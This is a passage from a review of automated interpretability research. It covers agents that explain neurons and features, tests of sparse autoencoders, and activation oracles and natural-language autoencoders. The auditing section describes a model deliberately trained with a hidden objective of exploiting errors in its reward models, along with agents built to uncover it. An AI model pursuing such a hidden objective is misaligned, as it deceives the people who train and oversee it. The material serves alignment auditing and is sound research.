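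Rott Shaham and colleagues also created 85 artificial neurons with known meanings. Each neuron's activation was an object detector's confidence that a concept was present in an image. Some neurons responded to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. People who saw the true meaning preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time, and to an expert's 53% of the time. The artificial neurons were probably easier to describe than many real ones, because they could only represent things an object detector recognises. Some real neurons respond to edges, or to a pattern of spokes that flowers and bicycle wheels share.

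### Spurious cues and bias

The best evidence for MAIA's experiments comes from a task where top-activating images are misleading. The researchers trained a network to distinguish four dog breeds in pictures where each breed usually had its own type of background. Its accuracy was 73.1% on pictures with the backgrounds changed. To improve on this, they gave MAIA the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer, and it selected 22 as responding to a breed regardless of the background.

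| Neurons used by the new classifier | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All the informative neurons | 50 | 77.9% |
| Chosen by a statistical method | 22 | 75.7% |
| Chosen from GPT-4V's descriptions of the top images | 23 | 69.0% |
| Chosen from MILAN's descriptions | 23 | 78.6% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |

GPT-4V did much worse when it only described the top images than when it ran experiments as part of MAIA. A likely reason is that a neuron for a dog breed and a neuron for that breed's usual background may have nearly the same top images. MAIA can tell them apart by generating images of the dog against a different background. The statistical method reached 86.5% with 22 neurons, but only when the researchers gave it pictures in which breed and background were unrelated, which MAIA did not have.

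The researchers also asked MAIA to look for bias in an image classifier by searching for pictures of a class that the classifier scored poorly. They describe this experiment as exploratory, and MAIA found only broad categories of failure. For some classes, such as flagpoles, it found no difference between the pictures it tried.

### When MAIA goes wrong

The quality of MAIA's experiments depends on its tools. Stable Diffusion sometimes drew a flag when MAIA asked for a flagpole without one, and the editing model sometimes removed the wrong object. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 improved MAIA's descriptions, though the improvement may be partly because DALL-E 3 also generated the test images.

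MAIA was also prone to confirmation bias. In one case it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any of the real images. It then stopped experimenting and wrote a description specific to that picture. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it instructed MAIA to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than before. Weaker models had worse problems. When the researchers replaced GPT-4V with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, it reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat that it had never generated.

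Later projects kept MAIA's basic design. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) has similar tools but runs on newer models and can reuse results from earlier experiments in its code. In *AnyBottle* (2026), MAIA labels visual concepts and has to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

### SAGE and the features of language models

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoder features. GPT-5 plays four roles. As the explainer, it reads the ten top-activating examples and proposes four explanations. As the designer, it writes a text that should activate the feature if an explanation is correct, and the program measures the real activation. As the analyzer, it interprets the result. As the reviewer, it decides whether to accept the explanation, reject it, refine it, or test it again with a different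 text. A feature that responds to several unrelated things can have several accepted explanations.

The catalogue Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE found that "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature, and concluded that it responded to "can't". Another feature responded to locks in computer code. The sentence "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate it, so SAGE added to the explanation that ordinary uses of the word don't activate the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues regard selected activating examples alone as weak evidence for a label, and tests on counterexamples and similar cases as stronger evidence. SAGE's loop produces some of this stronger evidence.

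Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-pass method on 12 layers across three language models, using GPT-5 for both methods. They had a model write sentences based on each explanation and measured "generative accuracy", the share of sentences that activated the feature at least half as strongly as the best example. Averaged over the 12 layers, SAGE scored 0.59 and Neuronpedia 0.30. The simulation scores, measured on examples that neither method had seen, were much closer, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia.

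The larger gain is partly due to SAGE's method, which improves explanations by writing text and checking whether it activates the feature. This is almost what generative accuracy measures. That measure also doesn't penalise an explanation for being too narrow. The comparison covered only ten features per layer, and SAGE used far more computation than the baseline. A fairer baseline would use the same number of tokens to write many explanations and pick the best, as Transluce had done for neurons.

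SAGE also uses so many tokens that it is hard to run on a whole dictionary. Each turn of the loop takes about 26,500 tokens, so even one turn for each of a million features would take about 26.5 billion. *SAEExplainer* (2026) instead trains the explainer beforehand on feedback from activations. Neuronpedia had described one feature as web development instructions, but text written from that description didn't activate the feature at all. The trained explainer correctly narrowed the description to the Dart programming language.

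### Agents that audit a whole model

An agent can also start with a whole model and look for problems without knowing which neurons or features matter. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game to test this kind of investigation. One group of researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and other teams had to discover it. The model had learned to do whatever it believed would earn a high rating from the models that scored answers in training, including exploiting their errors.

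Later that year, Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI agent. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presents three agents, each tested on models with planted flaws:

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden objective using chat, training data and interpretability tools | 13% of attempts, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behaviour that a researcher describes | 88% of runs told apart models with and without the behaviour |
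| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations with a model to find unspecified problems | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The investigator's main weakness was that it tended to fixate on early hypotheses, much as MAIA did. Running many agents in parallel helped because they didn't all get stuck on the same idea. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 43% of the time. Anthropic ran many agents, so their failures were probably related, or the final step sometimes overlooked a correct answer. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be too optimistic for new cases.

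Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning, though only someone who has the data can search it. In one example, the investigator used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. Using explanations this way is more practical than aiming for a high score on held-out text, because an imperfect explanation can still suggest what to test next.

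The red-teaming agent's result still depended on people reading the many conversations it flagged. Anthropic used the agent on Claude 4 before release, and it found behaviours that nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state that conversations tended to drift into. But a real model has no list of flaws to compare the findings with, so nobody knows what share the agent missed. Anthropic later released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, to test which tools help auditing agents most.

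### Known circuits and remembered answers

By 2026, researchers were also asking agents to explain circuits, which are groups of components that work together to produce one behaviour. One way to test an agent is to check whether it can reproduce published findings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tested this with six published circuit analyses. However, the papers may be in the language model's training data, so the agent could give the right answer from memory rather than from its experiments.

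Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided this by using 84 small artificial transformers, with 163 components whose roles they could derive from the programs that the transformers implement. One of these transformers computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A component in its first layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the second averages the results. The researchers' agent, HyVE, observes a component's activations, forms a hypothesis, and tests it by changing the activations. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, making up to three attempts in all.

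Removing the testing step lowered the share of circuits whose overall task HyVE identified correctly, from 83% to 69% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 75% to 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4. The tests therefore helped, although the full version also used more computation. In a sample that people checked, the three models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but they had more trouble with the tests. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but its code ran without errors only 52% of the time. Claude's code ran 93% of the time, but its tests often left part of the hypothesis unchecked.

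Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without telling it how to proceed. It identified as many tasks as HyVE did with the same model, but it changed the activations to test its explanation in only 15 cases. In four others, it worked out the task from sample inputs and outputs without loading the transformer, so its answers, even if correct, weren't evidence about how the transformer worked.

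Finally, the researchers tried HyVE on a circuit that had formed through ordinary training, a ten-component circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. The paper describing it appeared after the three models' training data ended, so that data was unlikely to contain the answer.

| Model running HyVE | Tasks identified, artificial circuits | Components explained correctly, Llama circuit |
|---|---|---|
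| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 6 of 10 |

Gemini did best on the artificial circuits and by far the worst on the natural one. Some components of the Llama circuit carry information about the answer but hardly affect it, and Gemini often described them as if they caused it. This result comes from only one natural circuit, but it suggests that an agent's success with planted answers can be a poor predictor of how well it will explain a model whose workings nobody designed.

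## Stricter tests of explanations, 2025 and 2026

By late 2024, a researcher could get a machine-written explanation of a feature and a detection score for less than a cent, and learned features usually scored much better than neurons. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether sparse autoencoders had really found the concepts a model works with. They ran the same software on untrained models, made the scoring harder, and checked whether explanations predicted what a feature does to the output. Others compared features with simpler tools on practical tasks. The groups found that an explanation could score high even if it was too broad, covered half of what a feature does, or described nothing the model had learned.

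### High scores without learning

In 2023, Anthropic's researchers had found automated tests that could distinguish the features of a trained one-layer model from those of a randomised one. Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on much larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of random versions of them. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. The third was similar but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model.

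Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing, in which a judge decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In many settings, explanations of the random models' features scored about as well as explanations of the trained model's features. The gap between random and trained models was smaller for larger models.

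The scores did fall almost to chance in a control experiment, in which Heap and colleagues used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests why the random models do well. A random network still gives the word "tasks" a similar vector each time it occurs, and an autoencoder can learn a direction for it. One feature in layer 24 of a random model was active on "tasks" in all its top examples. Llama explained it as "nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished", which makes a response to one token sound like a response to a general concept.

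A little algebra shows how the structure survives. Suppose the vectors that enter a layer have the form $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions of many concepts and $\mathbf{z}$ lists their strengths, nearly all of them zero. If the layer multiplies $\mathbf{x}$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are active, so an autoencoder can still look for them. Real layers also contain steps such as ReLU, which seemed to make the data even sparser in small artificial experiments. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve the sparse structure of language or add to it.

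The trained and random models did differ in how many tokens a feature responded to. To measure this, the researchers computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds only to "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, but in the random models it stayed lower. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. So training does produce more abstract features, but an average over 100 scores hides them. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't claiming autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

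Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They froze either the encoder, which decides when each feature is active, or the decoder, which holds the directions, at random values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma 2 2B. In a milder version, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Their main comparison was:

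| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of a judge that uses the explanation to pick out activating texts | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in recognising a concept, such as sentiment, from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An example of the last test is copying feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. On recognising concepts, Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that match a given concept by chance.

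The soft-frozen decoder isn't very random, so these numbers are less damaging than they look. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the restriction leaves a lot of room for learning. The stricter versions did worse. With a fully frozen decoder, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

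The same paper includes a test on artificial data. The researchers generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all from among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They think a new design that clearly beat the random versions would have stronger evidence in its favour.

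### Harder questions for the judge

Part of the problem is that detection and fuzzing usually test an explanation against random text. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) replaced the random text with hard negatives, sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature.

Suppose a feature is active on "discharge" only in its medical sense, and the explanation is "the word 'discharge'". Random sentences almost never contain the word, so a judge given 50 activating sentences and 50 random ones would classify all 100 correctly. If the random sentences were replaced with 50 similar ones found by search, 30 of them might use "discharge" about soldiers, debts or batteries. The judge would wrongly accept those 30, and the score would fall from 1.0 to 0.7.

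Ma and colleagues report that, on their harder test, existing methods tended to produce explanations that were too broad and ignored polysemanticity. They also replaced the single-phrase explanation with a structured list of components, and had the explainer refine it step by step along a tree of revisions. Both changes improved the explanations.

George Ma, who led that work, later studied features that researchers had labelled as "reasoning". In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that a sparsity penalty can favour a few stable cues over the varied content of reasoning. A feature may be more active on reasoning than on other text only because reasoning texts often contain words like "therefore". Their framework inserts tokens into text to test whether the tokens alone activate the feature, and has a language model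 look for counterexamples.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared existing metrics for scoring explanations and proposed two sanity checks for them. One randomly deletes many of a concept's correct labels, and the other adds many wrong ones. Either change makes the concept a much worse match for the neuron, so a sound score should drop, but many common scores hardly changed.

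An invented example shows how this happens. A neuron is active on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and a concept's labels match it perfectly, so every score starts at 1. Then someone deletes half the labels, or adds 100 wrong ones:

| Score | Half the labels deleted | 100 wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of labelled inputs that activate the neuron) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recall (share of activating inputs that have the label) | 0.5 | 1 |
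| Balanced accuracy (average of accuracy on active and inactive inputs) | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision does not drop when labels are missing, and recall does not drop when there are extra ones. Balanced accuracy barely changes when half the labels are wrong, because 100 mistakes are few next to 9,900 inactive inputs. This is a concern for detection tests that use equal numbers of active and random inactive texts, since they in effect measure balanced accuracy. IoU, which Network Dissection used in 2017, drops whether labels are missing or extra.

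Tests of whole autoencoders can also be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests. Chanin repeated the tests on one autoencoder with different random seeds, compared scores with known answers on artificial data, and checked whether the scores could distinguish different stages of training. Two of the tests, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using them.

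Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted OpenAI's simulation score to image models in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They split each picture into patches and captioned every patch with a captioning model. A language model then explained a feature from the captions and activations of five pictures, and predicted its activations on five more top-activating pictures and five random ones. Standard measures of an autoencoder, such as its reconstruction error and sparsity, correlated neither with this score nor with one another. A study with human participants supported the new score, so at least for these models, the standard measures are a bad substitute for testing explanations.

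### What a feature does to the output

Even an explanation that passes tests with hard negatives may describe only the text that activates a feature, not the feature's effect on the model's output. Researchers often use such explanations to choose features for steering, which depends on that effect. Huang and colleagues had already encountered this problem with GPT-2's neurons in 2023. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested for it on about 12,000 neurons and features from four models.

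The researchers tested each explanation in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the explanation passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers held the feature at a high value while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two other random features. A judge read the explanation and the three sets of texts and picked the set that matched. A judge who guessed would be right a third of the time.

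Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the usual explanations, written from activating text, with two kinds of output-centric description. The cheaper kind, VocabProj, needs no text at all. It takes the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}$ and computes

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v})$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final residual stream into a score for every token, and LayerNorm is the rescaling that comes just before. The entries of $\mathbf{w}$ show which tokens the feature would make more or less likely if it acted directly on the output. GPT-4o mini reads the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens and writes a description. The other kind, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short random texts, once normally and once with the feature held at a high value. GPT-4o mini then describes the feature from the tokens whose scores changed most.

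Explanations from activating text did better on the input test and output-centric ones did better on the output test, in some cases by 15 to 30 percentage points. The same was true for the descriptions of Llama's neurons that Transluce had selected from many candidates by simulation. Explanations based on all three kinds of evidence usually did better on both tests than those based on any single kind, by 6 to 10 points for Gemma 2.

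One feature is active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and strengthening it makes the model write about war. Either description alone is misleading, but together they suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". In a sample of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the input and output descriptions were similar for 41 and complementary for 23. For another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description. For the remaining 13, the two had no clear relation.

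Output-centric methods also helped activate "dead" features, which had never activated on the text researchers had searched. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these features from Gemma 2 2B and built test inputs from the tokens and descriptions that the methods produced. The inputs activated 62% of the dead features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful inputs were just a start-of-text marker and one token.

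The input test is lenient, since an explanation passes if it does even slightly better than neutral text. The output test is noisy. VocabProj works poorly in early layers because their effects pass through many more layers before reaching the output. Both output-centric methods describe features through individual tokens, so they are poorly suited to a feature that tracks, say, a word's position in a sentence.

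In January 2026, Liu and Deng's *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* classified features from weights alone, without activating text or an explainer. It treats a feature as a pair of vectors, an encoder vector that reads from the residual stream and a decoder vector that writes to it. Comparing the encoder vector with the model's token embeddings shows which tokens should activate the feature, and comparing the decoder vector with the unembedding matrix $W_U$ shows which tokens the feature should promote.

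A feature counts as "semantic" if its tokens form a coherent group, meaning that the top ten have similar spellings and similar vectors, and the feature's effect is concentrated on few tokens. One feature that passed, in Gemma 2 9B, promotes "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". On average, only about a quarter of Gemma's features passed for the tokens they promote, with a larger share passing in the first and last layers than in the middle.

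In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, features in the early layers mostly detected input tokens and promoted no coherent group of tokens, while over half of those in the last layer did promote one. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the models' designs, since Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to read and write tokens, while Llama 3.1 uses separate sets.

They then checked the classification by ablation. For 100 semantic features per layer, they set the feature to zero on a text that strongly activated it and measured the change in the score of its top token. In 88–100% of cases, depending on the model and layer, this change was larger than when they zeroed a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active at the same position. The typical change was also many times larger.

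The three quarters of Gemma's features that failed the test may include meaningful ones. A feature for sarcasm would probably fail, because no group of similarly spelled words expresses it. Other features may affect which earlier tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to, without promoting any recognisable word. An explanation that lists the texts that activate such a feature may be accurate but omit the feature's function. Liu and Deng also set the cut-offs themselves, at the median of one layer, so the trend across layers is more informative than the exact share of features that failed.

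### Usefulness as a test

If features are what a model really uses, they should help with practical tasks. *AxBench*, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tested this on Gemma 2 models with two tasks, recognising a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive on either task. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. For recognition, a simple method called difference-in-means did well. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

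Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Its researchers tried to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts not seen in training. Feldhus and Kopf note in their survey that the autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

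Lamsiyah and colleagues compared two ways of steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 when applied to the ordinary activations and 42.3 when applied to autoencoder features. The two results came from different layers, so the features may not account for the whole gap.

These comparisons aren't direct tests of explanations. A linear probe is trained on labelled examples of the concept it has to recognise, while an autoencoder learns its features without being given that concept. The choice of baseline also affects the result. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one study in which features beat a classifier that used only the last token's activations, and another in which their advantage shrank when the baseline could use every token. For steering, the labels may be partly responsible for poor results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would predict that someone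 who searches a catalogue for "war" and chooses a feature by its activating text may get one that doesn't make the model write about war.

Successful steering wouldn't show that a model uses the steered direction by itself either. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024), which a model with two activations, $(a, b)$, can illustrate. Suppose $a$ is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it's absent, but no later part of the model uses it. The output depends on $b$, which is always 0 on ordinary text. A researcher tests the direction $(1, 1)$ by copying its value from a text with the concept, $(1, 0)$, to a text without it, $(-1, 0)$. This adds $(1, 1)$ and gives $(0, 1)$. The output changes because $b$ is now 1, and $b$ changed only because $a$ differed between the two texts. The experiment appears to succeed, although the model never uses this route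 on ordinary text.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that most of the failures involve concepts researchers already had in mind. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues (2025) for the view that a reusable set of features can still help to discover concepts nobody has specified. Someone who wants to know why certain headlines attract readers can't train a probe for the reason, because they don't know it yet. But they can check which of 16,000 features are more active on popular headlines and read the explanations of those features. This view seems right, and it fits how Anthropic's auditing agents used interpretability tools to form hypotheses before testing them in conversation. It also makes good explanations more important, since a person looking for an unknown concept relies on the explanation to identify it.

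### Tracing a failure to its source

An explanation can score badly because the feature has no coherent meaning, which a better explainer can't fix, or because the explainer missed a pattern, which makes retraining the autoencoder unnecessary. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) presented a visual tool that helps researchers tell such cases apart.

The studies above and the tests of *DECODE* provide a clear example of each kind of failure:

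- **A bad feature.** One feature in Gemma 2 9B was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a feature of its own. The explanations of both features were accurate. The fault was the arbitrary division between them, which an expert noticed only by comparing the two side by side.
- **A bad explanation.** "Competitive business" describes the text that activates the feature for trade wars and bidding wars, but misses that the feature promotes talk of war. The feature itself makes sense.
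- **A bad score.** When *DECODE* classified features by their scores alone, it labelled 58% of those with no coherent pattern as "well explained".

Kim and colleagues tested the tool on a dictionary of 16,384 features. Each feature came with 20 examples from across its activation range, explanations by three different language models, and three scores per explanation. The tool shows where the three explanations agree, on the assumption that agreement makes an explanation more credible. An expert first looks for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily, then judges whether the remaining features have faithful explanations. For those that don't, the expert decides whether the explainers missed a pattern in wording or in context, or whether there was no pattern to find. The experts judged a small sample by hand, and a classifier trained on their judgments labeled the rest.

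Three experts each spent about two hours on this. Their final counts, which include the classifier's labels, were:

| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Explanation missed a pattern in context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Explanation missed a pattern in wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Concept split arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

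By these counts, slightly under half the features had good explanations, and most of the failures came from the autoencoder rather than the explainer. If that's right, better prompts would help only a minority of the failed features. Two of the experts largely ignored the automated scores, and the third never changed a judgement because of them.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the overall pattern. One of the paper's authors, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, labelled 233 features as a reference set. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement across all five categories, the experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 against this set, but the classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The experts judged only about 100 features each by hand, so nearly all the counts in the table come from the classifier. The reference set contained mostly difficult cases, so the classifier may do better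 on ordinary features. The rule based on scores alone was also lenient, because it used the tool's cut-offs, which are set low for a first screening.

The largest group of failures, "no coherent pattern", may also combine different kinds of features. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features with several meanings, or features best described by their effect on the output, might need a separate category. The experts saw only activating text, so a feature that promotes gendered pronouns after various function words would have looked like noise to them.

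## Models trained to put activations into words, 2024 to 2026

Catalogues such as Neuronpedia store one explanation for each feature. To find out what a model represents at a given token, a researcher has to look up every active feature, which can mean hundreds, and work out what they mean together. From 2024, researchers also tried the more direct approach of feeding the whole residual stream vector at one token to a language model and having that model describe it. These models receive the activation itself, rather than the texts and activation strengths that Transluce's fine-tuned explainer had read.

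### Patchscopes, LatentQA and activation oracles

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training. The researcher replaces the vector for one token of a prompt with an activation from somewhere else and lets the model continue.

LatentQA (Pan and colleagues, also 2024) trains the model to answer questions about activations. In the training conversations, an instruction gives an AI assistant some trait, such as talking like a pirate. The model receives activations from a conversation and a question like "What is the assistant's tone?" The researchers know the right answer because the instruction determines the trait.

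Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this training to make a general question-answerer. They kept the LatentQA data and added yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a review is positive. They also had the oracle predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received. Any text can supply examples of this last kind, and the full training set had about a million examples. To insert an activation $\mathbf{v}$, the program adds it to the oracle's own residual stream $\mathbf{h}$ at a placeholder token, rescaled to the same length:

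$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The researchers tested the oracles on models with secrets. Twenty models had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. On another kind of secret, the scores were closer, at 59% and 52%. The oracles' training data included no activations from models with secrets, so they had learned something more general than the training tasks. But Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little evidence.

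An oracle that can recover the surrounding text from an activation can answer many questions just by reading that text, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it has interpreted anything. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that on some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the describing model could get from the original input.

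Karvonen and colleagues ruled this shortcut out in one test. They fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave an oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but the answers weren't in the prompt, so the oracles must have got some of them from elsewhere.

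A more basic limit of supervised training is that researchers can write training examples only where they already know what an activation should contain. The question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model believes its user is Russian could answer "yes" because the question makes that seem likely.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which describes a method that needs no questions or known answers. The method trains two models together. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes an explanation of it, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from the explanation alone. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a few short paragraphs of English, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces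 features that someone still has to interpret. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time.

Both models start as copies of the subject model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $z$ the explanation, and $\mathrm{AV}$ and $\mathrm{AR}$ the verbalizer and reconstructor, training minimises the average squared error

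$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid\mathbf{h})}\big[\|\mathbf{h}-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\big]$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\|\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2}$$

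If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gives an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a middle layer as input. Training therefore begins with a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes the features a language model would probably use to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

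The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reward for each explanation is the negative of its reconstruction error. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the new explanations. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from how it wrote after the warm start. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

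This takes a lot of computation. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer also writes up to about 500 tokens to explain each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Finding a cause and changing a rhyme

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and suggested that the model had taken the user for someone whose first language was Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language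 of the reply long before the model used it and hardly mentioned any others.

This NLA output led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. They checked the data and found that some examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in its original language. It is hard to think of a question for an activation oracle that would have led them to the same idea.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an explanation describes something that affects the output. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the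 reconstructor and took the difference:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}})-\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

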